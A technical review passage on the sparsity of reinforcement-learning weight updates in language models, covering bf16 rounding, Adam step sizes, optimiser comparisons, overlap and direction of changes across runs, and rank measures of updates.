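During reinforcement learning, the optimiser adjusts almost every weight at almost every step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights are unchanged after a single step. Most of the adjustments are smaller than the distance between neighbouring bf16 values, so they disappear when the training software rounds the result. This effect, which Miahi and Belilovsky call update absorption, accounts for nearly all of the sparsity of single steps. The sparsity of whole runs is harder to explain this way, because many small steps in the same direction eventually add up to a change large enough to appear in bf16.

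### From the gradient to the stored weight

A weight goes through four stages in each training step:

1. The loss gives the weight a gradient. In the GRPO runs of Miahi and Belilovsky, about 99% of gradients were non-zero, whatever the model or learning rate.
2. Adam converts the gradient into a step that is usually no longer than the learning rate $\eta$.
3. The optimiser adds the step to the weight.
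4. The software rounds the result to the nearest bf16 value, which the model uses the next time it processes text.

The dense gradients rule out the simplest explanation of sparsity, that most weights receive no training signal. The signal disappears at the fourth stage. A weight that starts on a bf16 value returns to it whenever the change is smaller than half the spacing between neighbouring values. For a weight between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ in size, that means

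$$|\Delta w| < 2^{e-8}$$

For example, 0.0200195 is a bf16 value close to 0.02. The next value up is 0.0201416, about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ away, and the halfway point is 0.0200806. A step of $10^{-6}$ takes the weight to 0.0200205, which rounds back to 0.0200195. Passing the halfway point takes about 61 such steps in the same direction, or about 6 steps of $10^{-5}$.

The table below repeats this calculation for other weights. The last column uses a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the lower of the supervised fine-tuning rates for the 7B Olmo 3 models.

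| Size of weight | Half the bf16 spacing | Steps of $10^{-6}$ | Steps of $10^{-5}$ | Steps of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | about 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | about 31 | about 3 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | about 61 | about 6 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.0039 | about 3,900 | about 390 | about 78 |

A single step at a typical SFT learning rate can visibly change most weights. At the lower learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, a weight of ordinary size needs dozens of steps in the same direction to change visibly. Weights above 1, such as many normalisation weights, could drift one way for thousands of steps without any visible change.

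### Bf16-only training and 32-bit master weights

The effect of a step too small to change a bf16 weight depends on how the optimiser stores the weights. Some training setups save memory by keeping them only in bf16. Each step is then rounded separately, and any step that rounds to zero change is permanently lost. With steps of $10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.02 would still be at its starting value after a million steps. Only weights smaller than about 0.0005 could move at all. Near 0.0004, the bf16 spacing is about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, so rounding nearly doubles the step.

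The more common setup, mixed-precision training, keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights. The optimiser adds every step to the master copy, and the software makes a new bf16 copy from it for the model to compute with. Near 0.02, 32-bit values are only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so the master copy records a step of $10^{-6}$ almost exactly. If the steps all go in the same direction, the bf16 copy stays the same for about 61 steps, jumps to the next value, and stays there for about another 122.

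In a single step, most bf16 weights don't change, with or without master weights. In bf16-only training, rounding discards each small step, so a large weight can't move even if its gradients always have the same sign. Master weights accumulate these steps over the run, so a bf16 weight ends unchanged only if its steps add up to less than half the bf16 spacing.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found that steps lost to rounding affect how developers should tune the learning rate. They trained only the last $k$ blocks (groups of layers) of a model and looked for the best learning rate for each $k$. The best rate fell roughly in proportion to $1/k$ with 32-bit master weights, but roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ with weights kept only in bf16. Going from 1 block to 16 therefore means dividing the learning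 rate by about 16 in the first case but only by about 4 in the second.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that, in bf16-only training, the share of weights that move at all grows in proportion to the learning rate. Halving the rate halves both the size of the intended steps and the share that survive rounding, so the model makes about a quarter of the progress per step. In their measurements, the fraction of the intended progress that survived rounding rose roughly in line with the learning rate before levelling off. They also considered stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct. This removes the effect, and the best learning rate again follows the $1/k$ rule.

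Chen and colleagues observed the two rules in SFT and DPO on models with 1B to 7B parameters, and in RLVR on an 8B model. Absorption therefore also occurs outside reinforcement learning. It affects any training whose steps are small compared with the spacing between stored numbers.

### How far Adam moves a weight

Adam's step can exceed the learning rate, so the claim that most steps are too small to see needs an upper limit. Miahi and Belilovsky derive one from the two running averages that Adam keeps, $\hat m$ for the gradient and $\hat v$ for its square. Two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, control how slowly these averages forget old gradients. After many steps, the weight that $\hat v$ puts on any past gradient is at least

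$$c = \frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_1}$$

times the weight that $\hat m$ puts on it. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so $\hat v \ge c\,\hat m^2$. Dividing gives the limit

$$|\Delta w| \le \eta \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

With PyTorch's default settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the limit is $10\eta$. Many language-model developers set $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which lowers the limit to about $1.4\eta$. Even the lower limit is hard to reach in practice. Miahi and Belilovsky constructed an extreme case for the default settings, with 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones, and the step peaked at $6.6\eta$. They expect ordinary steps to be about $\eta$ or shorter, although they did not measure the ratio of step size to $\eta$ during training.

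A typical step is about the size of the learning rate, $\eta$, which is too small to change most weights after rounding. At their learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, such a step leaves a weight unchanged if its magnitude is above roughly $256\eta$, or about 0.00077. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in their five models were above this threshold. In practice, 99% of weights didn't change, and they attribute much of the gap to gradients that keep changing sign.

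Other measurements support that explanation. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam's running average with the next gradient at step 50 of a GRPO run on a 1.7B Qwen3 model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.007, compared with 0.997 in an SFT run with the same learning rate. These are single measurements, but they suggest that the directions of successive reinforcement-learning gradients are almost unrelated, at least over the few steps that the average covers.

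If the gradients at a weight were pure noise, Adam's averaging would shrink the typical step to

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} \approx 0.23\,\eta$$

This fits the observed sparsity well. A 32-bit master weight can lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, so the chance that a step crosses one is roughly the step's length divided by the bf16 spacing. For a weight near 0.01 and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, full-length steps would cross a boundary about 5% of the time, and steps shortened by noise about 1% of the time. The shorter steps would therefore leave about 99% of such weights unchanged, in line with the sparsity usually observed.

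### Sparsity from one step to the next

In Miahi and Belilovsky's 400-step runs, per-step sparsity had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and even the steps that changed the most weights left about 98% of them unchanged.

Sparsity fell as they raised the learning rate, as absorption predicts, because larger steps cross more rounding boundaries. They could raise the rate only so far before training broke down, and every stable rate gave high sparsity. In a separate deployment with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, sending only the changed weights reduced the data by a factor of about 130, compared with 79 in their benchmark at $3 \times 10^{-6}$. This fits the same pattern, but the deployment also changed other settings, so the learning rate may not account for the whole difference.

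As the learning rate rose from zero to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ over the first 20 steps of each run, per-step sparsity fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It then recovered to 99–99.5% over the next 20 to 30 steps, even though the learning rate stayed at its maximum. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages, which needed time to settle. The learning rate sets the scale of the updates, but the consistency of the gradients also affects how many survive rounding.

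Fresh samples from the model matter little for the sparsity of a single step. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained the model on answers up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same at each step. This leaves open whether fresh samples matter over a whole run. Mukherjee and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that sparsity over a whole run comes mainly from training on text close to the model's own output.

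The paper's main text says these main runs used 32-bit master weights, but an appendix describes the same results as pure bf16. The difference is small for single steps, since a separate run of the 1.5B model with master weights gave a sparsity above 99.4%. It matters more over many steps, because bf16 weights 32 steps apart were still about 97% identical, as one would expect if large weights could not move at all. The slow growth in changed weights may therefore not occur in training with master weights.

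### The same update in different number formats

If rounding hides the changes, a more precise number format should reveal them. Hu and colleagues tested this on a GRPO run with their 30B Qwen3 model by counting how many weights changed at each transfer under each of four formats.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Weights changed per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit master weights | 23 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 10 | 2.43% |
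| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| fp8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

Only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same. The optimiser did the same work in all four rows, so the number format alone raised the sparsity from under 1% to over 99.9%.

Hu and colleagues also found that the share of changed bf16 weights fell from about 0.75% in the first transfers to below 0.56% by the eighth. Adam alone could cause this decline. On the first step, each running average contains a single gradient, so Adam moves every weight by the full $\eta$. As later gradients partly cancel in the average, the steps get shorter.

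These hidden changes don't immediately affect the model's output, because the trainer and the machines that generate answers both compute with the bf16 copy. They affect the output only once later steps add enough to them to change that copy. Until then, the model in use has the same weights as before, so the lack of change is not just a measurement error.

Training entirely in 32 bits also removes the rounding from the model's computation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on a 3B Qwen2.5 model, mainly to find out why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of earlier skills. Zhu and colleagues report that sparsity mostly vanished in those experiments with 32-bit storage, although task performance did not improve. Miahi and Belilovsky cite the same result but describe the sparsity as eliminated. The model could evidently learn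 the task without a sparse update.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the sparsity nor the size of an update consistently tracked how much a model forgot. The KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task, was a better predictor. In their language-model experiments, a curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

A 32-bit comparison counts any movement as a change, whether a weight moves by a billionth or a thousandth. The near-zero update sparsity in 32-bit weights therefore shows that the optimiser changes almost every weight, but not that it changes them all by similar amounts.

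### Training without Adam

Adam makes updates denser because it enlarges steps for weights with small gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not do this, so a weight with a tiny gradient barely moves. Miahi and Belilovsky expected that SGD's updates might be at least as sparse as Adam's if training caps the size of the gradients, but they did not test this.

*Do We Need Adam?* contains such a test. It compares SGD with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, and with two optimisers that each use only one of Adam's two steps. SGD with momentum averages past gradients, and RMSProp rescales gradients. The table shows the share of weights that changed over whole GRPO runs, at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$.

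| Model and task | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 8.7% | 13.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, maths | 8.9% | 13.6% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, code | 8.0% | not listed | not listed | 0.06% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, generated puzzles | 13.3% | not listed | not listed | 0.16% |

In the 8B model, SGD changed roughly 800,000 of 8 billion weights by more than the tolerance. The model still averaged 70.0% on six maths and science tests, compared with 69.5% after training with AdamW. SGD changed at most 0.46% of the weights in any experiment.

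Rescaling accounts for the difference in density, since the two optimisers that rescale changed many weights while the others changed very few. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that Adam enlarges small steps that rounding would otherwise remove, and their measurements fit this. AdamW divides its steps by the typical size of the gradient, so its learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is not comparable with SGD's rate of 0.1. After that division, most of AdamW's effective rates in a code run were between 1 and 10, so SGD's steps were about 10 to 100 times smaller for most weights.

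The tolerance also matters more when steps are this short. A weight that moved by $10^{-8}$ at each of 270 steps would move at most $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ in total, well below the tolerance of $10^{-5}$, so it would count as unchanged. But a change that small could still alter the bf16 value of a weight smaller than about 0.0007. The true share of changed bf16 weights may therefore be well above 0.01%, though probably still far below AdamW's. SGD also reached a similar reward at a learning rate of 1, where its steps would be ten times longer. The lowest figures therefore depend on the chosen learning rate as well as the optimiser.

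The PPO runs in *Do We Need Adam?* also hint that the learning rate matters. With AdamW, training changed 12.1% of the weights in the 8B model that writes the answers, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and about 61.1% of the weights in the critic, PPO's reward-predicting network, at $10^{-5}$. A higher share at the higher rate is what we would expect if rounding absorbs small updates, but the critic also differs in that it learns from prediction errors, not from the policy-gradient loss.

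### Rounding as cause or amplifier

Researchers agree that rounding hides small changes and that a higher learning rate reveals them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and report that most of the sparsity disappeared, though they give no percentages. They disagree with Miahi and Belilovsky about how much of the sparsity rounding and small learning rates leave unexplained.

Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity mainly to bf16 rounding and small learning rates. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, so developers choose low ones, which keep most steps below the rounding threshold. Zhu and colleagues think rounding amplifies the sparsity. In their account, the starting model steers reinforcement learning towards certain regions of each weight matrix, and updates to other regions are so small that rounding hides them. They point out that their training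 software keeps the optimiser's running averages and gradient sums in 32 bits, and conclude that precision alone can't explain the sparsity.

The disagreement comes partly from measuring changes over different numbers of steps. Miahi and Belilovsky studied changes over 1 to 32 steps, while Zhu and colleagues mostly compared the start and end of whole runs. Rounding is enough to explain the sparsity of a single step's update. Over a whole run with master weights, Zhu and colleagues are right that something else must keep the total change small. If a weight near 0.02 moved by $10^{-6}$ in the same direction at each of 1,400 steps, it would travel 0.0014, more than 20 times the distance needed for a visible change.

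That something else could simply be noise. If the gradients at a weight are independent and average to zero, its steps mostly cancel, and after $T$ steps it typically ends up about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ from where it started. This assumption gives a rough prediction of how many bf16 weights would match their starting values, with no preference for any region of the model:

| Steps | Learning rate | Unchanged near 0.01 | Unchanged near 0.02 |
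|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | $10^{-6}$ | 94% | almost 100% |
| 500 | $10^{-6}$ | 83% | 99% |
| 1,400 | $10^{-6}$ | 59% | 90% |
| 8,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 27% | 50% |
| 1,400 | $10^{-5}$ | 7% | 13% |

The first two rows are close to the shares of unchanged weights that Mukherjee and colleagues measured with AdamW at the same learning rate, which were 91.3% after about 270 steps on the 8B model and 86.7% after 500 steps on the 1.7B model. The last row suggests that a tenfold higher learning rate could change most of the weights instead of a minority. The prediction is less accurate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Its steps may have been smaller than the calculation assumes or its weights larger, or most weights may have received the consistently weak pushes that Zhu and colleagues describe.

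Noise and rounding could thus explain much of how many weights change, but they say less about where the changes fall. Zhu and colleagues found that changed weights form bands along the rows and columns of a matrix. Within a single run, the bands stayed in the same places while the number of changes grew. Rounding favours small weights wherever they are, so it would produce bands only if the small weights themselves lay in bands. The two explanations compare as follows:

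| Observation | Rounding and a small learning rate | A bias in where changes fall |
|---|---|---|
| About 99% of bf16 weights survive each step unchanged | sufficient | not needed |
| Almost all 32-bit weights change | predicted | compatible |
| Sparsity falls as the learning rate rises | predicted | compatible, as weak pushes become visible |
| Small weights change more often | predicted | not needed |
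| Many weights match their starting values after a whole run with master weights | sufficient only if steps mostly cancel or stay very small | sufficient if most weights receive weak pushes |
| Changes form stable bands of rows and columns | only if small weights form the same bands | predicted |

Hu and colleagues adopt the explanation of Zhu and colleagues for their own results, but their comparison of number formats is consistent with either explanation, because both predict dense 32-bit changes and sparse bf16 ones. A more direct test would measure how far each 32-bit master weight moves over a run, before any rounding, and map the distances. If the same bands appeared in that map, rounding could not have created them. If the distances were similar everywhere and only the bf16 copy showed bands, the pattern would come from the sizes of the starting weights.

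## Whether separate runs change the same weights

Two reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights, but each also changes many that the other doesn't. The overlap is larger than it would be if every weight were equally likely to change. Much of this overlap may come from weight size, because small weights need smaller updates to change visibly. The two runs' updates to the shared weights tend to point in unrelated directions.

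### One-sided overlap and Jaccard overlap

Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of weights that two runs change. Mukherjee and colleagues measure one-sided overlap, the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changes:

$$o_1 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1|}, \qquad o_2 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_2|}$$

Zhu and colleagues use Jaccard overlap, which divides the shared weights by all the weights that at least one run changes:

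$$J = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1 \cup I_2|}$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights. One run changes 400 of them, another changes 200, and 150 weights are changed by both. Then $o_1 = 150/400 = 37.5\%$, $o_2 = 150/200 = 75\%$ and $J = 150/(400 + 200 - 150) \approx 0.33$.

Each measure needs a chance level for comparison. If the second run picked its 200 weights at random, it would hit about 20% of the first run's weights, because it changes 20% of the model. The chance level for $o_1$ is therefore the share of weights that the second run changes, and the chance level for $o_2$ is the share that the first run changes, here 40%. For runs that change shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights, the chance level for Jaccard overlap is

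$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

which is 0.15 in the example. Jaccard figures look lower for the same amount of agreement. If two runs change equally many weights, a one-sided overlap of 60% is a Jaccard overlap of only 0.43.

### Different seeds, data and algorithms

Mukherjee and colleagues compared three pairs of runs at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. The first pair differed only in random seed, the second only in training data, and the third in seed, data and algorithm.

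| What differed | Run | Weights changed | Also changed in the other run | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | seed 42 | 36.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Seed | seed 123 | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | Tulu preference data | 36.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Data | PRIME answers | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | DPO | 12.9% | 59.1% | 23.0% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | PRIME | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

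Every overlap is well above chance, but the agreement is only partial. Even when only the seed differed, about 40% of the weights that one run changed did not change in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using a method that needs little compute, such as DPO, to find which weights to train, then training those weights with a method that needs more. In their own comparison, training only the weights that DPO changed would have left out two thirds of those that PRIME changed.

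In the table, the seed and data comparisons used DPO on the 8B Tulu model, and the third comparison was between a new DPO run and the public Eurus-2 PRIME model. Only the PRIME run was on-policy, meaning it learned from the model's own samples, so the table does not compare any two on-policy runs.

### Different reinforcement-learning runs from one model

Zhu and colleagues compared five public RLVR models that started from the same 1.5B model. For each of the seven large matrices in one middle block, they averaged the Jaccard overlap of the changed weights over all pairs of models. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. A typical overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights one run changed also changed in another, compared with about 60% by chance.

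The five runs may not be fully independent. Zhu and colleagues describe the runs' training data as disjoint, but two of the five are successive releases of ProRL, and the paper lists the same mixed data for both.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) is better controlled. It trained one 4B model with SFT, then ran GRPO on it separately for maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Each run used the same learning rate for 400 steps and changed about 30% of the weights. In one layer, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of weights changed by any two runs was 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.18 by chance. The maths and coding runs overlapped about as much in eight other layers.

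The subject made almost no difference to the overlap. Maths overlapped with tool use as much as with coding, and slightly more than with science. If reinforcement learning changed the weights that a task depends on, related subjects should overlap more than unrelated ones. The results better fit the explanation that some property of the starting model makes certain weights more likely to change, whatever the task.

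### Stripes in the weight matrices

Zhu and colleagues also mapped where the changes fall. For each position in a matrix, they calculated the share of the five runs that changed it:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} M^{(r)}_{ij}$$

where $M^{(r)}_{ij}$ is 1 if run $r$ changed the weight in row $i$ and column $j$, and 0 otherwise. If the runs had changed scattered positions, the map would look like noise. Instead it showed stripes, in which most runs had changed most of the weights.

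The stripes ran along rows in the query, key and value matrices, which feed the model's attention heads, and along columns in the output matrix, which collects the heads' results. Both patterns follow individual coordinates within a head, since each row of the query matrix produces one coordinate and each column of the output matrix reads one. The share of changed weights varied within heads as well as between them, so the stripes don't simply separate active heads from inactive ones. Zhu and colleagues found similar stripes in an 8B Llama model and a 24B Mistral model.

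The stripes also stayed in the same places throughout a single 1,200-step run. This pattern was clear along the query rows and output columns but much weaker across the query columns and output rows.

The stripes are stable, but the set of changed weights grows during training. *PRISM* (2026) followed reinforcement learning on two other model families, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, and counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 1% of its size. The share of changed weights rose from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960. Most of the distance from the starting weights came in the first 200 to 400 steps, so the set kept growing after the overall update had nearly stopped getting larger. Together, the two studies suggest that some rows and columns keep a higher rate of change throughout training, while the number of changed weights increases.

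### The effect of weight size on chance overlap

The chance levels above assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is unrealistic for bf16 checkpoints because rounding hides more of the changes to large weights. If two unrelated runs both mainly change small weights, they will overlap by more than these chance levels.

Suppose half the weights in a model have a 60% chance of changing and the other half have a 13.4% chance. A run then changes 36.7% of the weights on average, the same share as in the seed comparison. Two independent runs both change a given weight with probability $0.60^2 = 0.36$ in the first half and $0.134^2 = 0.018$ in the second, or 0.189 on average. The expected one-sided overlap is $0.189/0.367$, or about 51%. This is 15 points above the uniform chance level, even though the runs share only the sizes of their starting weights.

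In general, if weight $i$ changes with probability $p_i$ in each run, the expected overlap is

$$o = \bar p + \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability. The more the probabilities vary, the more two unrelated runs overlap. Probabilities of 66% and 7% for the two halves would be enough to produce the full 60.5% that Mukherjee and colleagues observed.

A rough calculation shows whether differences that large are plausible. It assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution with a median size of 0.0135, near the middle of the range that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. It also assumes that each run moves every weight by a random amount, with the same typical size for all weights, and then rounds the result to bf16. That typical size is set so that each run changes the observed share of weights. The last two columns compare the resulting overlap with the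 published overlap.

| Comparison | Measure | Uniform chance | Weight size alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, Mukherjee and colleagues | one-sided | 36.7% | about 60% | 60.5% |
| Two datasets, share of the PRIME-data run | one-sided | 36.7% | about 73% | 67.1% |
| DPO and PRIME, share of the DPO run | one-sided | 23.0% | about 60% | 59.1% |
| Five 1.5B models, Zhu and colleagues | Jaccard | about 0.43 | about 0.55 | about 0.58 |
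| Five subjects, *To Mix or To Merge* | Jaccard | 0.18 | about 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| Maths and coding, ignoring changes under 1% | Jaccard | 0.05 | about 0.41 | 0.41 |

Predictions from weight size alone come close to the observed overlap in every row, and in the data comparison they exceed it. The last row is the most demanding test because it uses the same typical move as the row above, without further adjustment. At a tolerance of 1%, the observed overlap is eight times the uniform chance level, but this is not strong evidence of a shared set of weights because independent runs would produce the same result. Small weights are the most likely to move by more than 1% of their size in any run.

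The calculation doesn't rule out that runs tend to change the same weights for reasons other than their size. Real weights don't follow a perfect normal distribution, and some may typically move further than others. Wu and colleagues compared two 7B maths models, MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, and found that 11.53% of all weights changed in both. That is 81% of the weights that changed in MATH-RL, more than the 59% to 72% that weight size alone predicts, depending on the tolerance. The excess could come from a tendency to change particular weights, or from whole matrices that changed more than others in both runs.

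No paper that compares the overlap between runs with the overlap expected by chance also controls for weight size. Zhu and colleagues come closest. They found that changed weights are among the smallest weights more often than expected by chance, and they attribute this to rounding. Their experiment with rotated weight matrices doesn't establish whether weight size explains the overlap between runs, because rotation also changes the size of each weight.

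Researchers could control for starting size without any new training. They would sort the weights into narrow groups by starting size, measure the share of each group that each run changed, and calculate the expected overlap from those shares. Overlap above that level would be evidence that runs tend to change the same weights for reasons other than size. The same method could test whether the stripes only mark rows and columns of small weights. If so, the stripes should disappear among weights of equal size.

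### Shared positions and unrelated directions

Overlap measures don't show whether a weight went up or down. Wu and colleagues compared the direction of updates by calculating cosine similarity layer by layer for two pairs of models. One pair was MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, and the other was two 1.5B maths models, DeepScaleR and RLinf-math. In nearly every layer, the cosine was close to zero, so the two updates in each pair pointed in almost unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues conclude that separate reinforcement-learning runs find different shortcuts through weight space and don't converge on shared directions.

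This is compatible with a large overlap in positions. Suppose two runs both change the same four weights, one by $(+1, +1, -1, -1)$ and the other by $(+1, -1, +1, -1)$. Their Jaccard overlap is 1, the highest possible. But two of the weights move the same way and two move opposite ways, so the contributions cancel:

$$\cos = \frac{1 - 1 - 1 + 1}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{4}} = 0$$

MATH-RL and Oat-Zero fit this pattern almost exactly. Both runs changed 11.53% of the weights, and about 49% of those (5.60 percentage points) moved in opposite directions. Knowing that one run changed a weight helps a lot in predicting whether the other changed it, but gives almost no information about the direction. A simple explanation is that the starting model, including the sizes of its weights, largely determines which changes become visible, while the training samples and random noise determine their signs.

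The weights that changed in both DeepScaleR, a maths model, and DeepCoder, a coding model, make up 18.45% of all weights. About 90% of these shared weights moved in the same direction, and those that moved in opposite directions make up only 1.92% of all weights. Independent runs are unlikely to agree so closely. The two models may share part of their training, although Wu and colleagues list the same original 1.5B model as the starting point for both. Any shared training would also have raised the average overlap in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of five models, which included these two.

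*ACLArena* (2026) shows how strongly shared training can affect the cosine between updates. It reports on one model trained with reinforcement learning on several kinds of task in turn. The updates after the e-commerce and instruction-following stages had a cosine of 0.98 when both were measured from the original model, because the later update contained the earlier one. When each stage was measured from its own starting checkpoint, no two updates had a cosine above 0.004 in absolute value.

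Near-zero cosines also occur outside reinforcement learning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) fine-tuned small language models on different kinds of text and found cosines of 0.001 to 0.006 between most of the updates. Yet the 16 strongest directions on one side of each update overlapped by 0.10 to 0.22, where 1 means that they span the same space. The updates used some of the same directions but combined them differently. Wu and colleagues say that SFT models converge on shared directions, but they report cosines only for pairs of reinforcement-learning models.

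A low cosine similarity between two weight updates doesn't always mean that the runs learned different things. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports cosines between 0.07 and 0.36 for LoRA runs with the same loss but different random seeds. LoRA starts from a random matrix, which gave the two updates different input directions, but their main output directions matched almost perfectly. Models with weights partway between the two performed about as well as the originals, which suggests that both runs had reached the same solution. Full fine-tuning has no such random matrix, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to the models that Wu and colleagues studied.

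Some evidence suggests that separate reinforcement-learning runs change weights in slightly similar directions. *To Mix or To Merge* compared its five runs in pairs, using only the weights that both runs had changed, and found small but positive cosines. The runs on the three reasoning subjects (maths, coding and science) were more similar to each other than to those on instruction following or tool use. The directions of the changes therefore seem to depend on the task, unlike their positions. But the comparison first compressed each update to 256 numbers, which adds a random error of about 0.06 to each cosine, so very small similarities are hard to distinguish from zero.

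*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for reinforcement learning to share less of its direction than SFT. It assumes that the gradient for each answer has a large part $\mu$ common to all tasks and a smaller part $\epsilon_i$ of its own. SFT averages these gradients, so $\mu$ remains. Methods such as GRPO weight them by advantages $A_i$ that add up to zero within each group of answers, so $\mu$ cancels:

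$$\sum_i A_i(\mu + \epsilon_i) = \mu \sum_i A_i + \sum_i A_i \epsilon_i = \sum_i A_i \epsilon_i$$

If the task-specific part of the SFT gradient is at most a tenth as large as $\mu$, the theory guarantees a cosine of at least 0.65 between the SFT gradients of two tasks. The near-zero cosines between ordinary fine-tuning runs suggest that this similarity doesn't last for a whole run, at least in the small models tested. The theory describes gradients at a single point in training, but an update is the sum of many steps, and a common direction may matter mainly at the beginning.

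Unrelated directions could make models harder to combine, and Wu and colleagues found that they did. Averaging the weights of MATH-RL and Oat-Zero gave a model that scored 63.0% on the MATH benchmark, below both originals (72.5% and 80.1%) and their starting model (71.5%). Averaging two SFT models gave 71.9%, slightly above the better of the two. But *To Mix or To Merge* successfully combined all five of its reinforcement-learning models, using a method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts in sign. The combined model averaged 61.0% on nine tests, compared with 61.2% for a single model trained on all five subjects. Those five runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used nearly identical settings, whereas MATH-RL and Oat-Zero came from separate projects. The training recipe may therefore matter more for merging than the use of reinforcement learning.

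## Whether the updates are low rank

Reinforcement-learning updates are not strictly low rank, because almost all of their singular values are clearly above zero. However, their energy is spread unevenly. In three models that Yu and colleagues measured, the strongest of a thousand or more possible directions held about 6% to 8% of the energy in a typical weight matrix's update. Amplifying that direction and adding only it to the starting model can produce a model that reasons about as well as the fully trained one.

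Whether these updates look low rank depends on how rank is measured. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. But Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a single rank-one piece of each matrix's update was enough to recover nearly all of the trained model's accuracy.

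### Numerical rank, stable rank and energy

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$ of an update give the strengths of its separate directions. Numerical rank counts the ones above a threshold, usually a small fraction $\tau$ of the largest:

$$\text{rank}_\tau(\Delta W) = |\{i : \sigma_i > \tau\,\sigma_1\}|$$

Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction. It is near 1 when one direction dominates and rises as the energy spreads out:

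$$\text{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The third measure is the share of the energy in the top $k$ directions:

$$e_k = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}$$

For a single matrix, $e_1$ is simply 1 divided by the stable rank.

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1 has full rank at $\tau = 10^{-5}$, because all its singular values exceed the threshold of 0.0001. The squared singular values add up to $100 + 9.99 = 109.99$, so the stable rank is about 1.1 and one direction holds 91% of the energy.

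If the largest singular value is 1 instead of 10, it is still ten times as large as any other, but its direction holds only $1/10.99$, or 9%, of the energy, and the stable rank is about 11. Reinforcement-learning updates look more like this second matrix, with one direction that stands out but most of the energy in the others.

### Measurements of real updates

Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the ranks of the update matrices in each model. The averages were 99.8% of the maximum possible rank for the 8B Tulu model trained with DPO, 99.5% for Eurus-2 with PRIME, 99.4% for DeepSeekMath with GRPO and 99.2% for Llama 3 8B with KTO. They conclude that reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning, unlike LoRA, does not confine the update to a low-rank subspace.

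Yu and colleagues applied all three measures to the same updates. The table gives the median over each model's weight matrices.

| Training | Numerical rank | Stable rank | Energy in top direction | Energy in top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation, 1.5B | 100% | 82.8 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers, 1.5B | 100% | 46.5 | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers, 1.5B | 100% | 27.6 | 3.6% | 18.5% |
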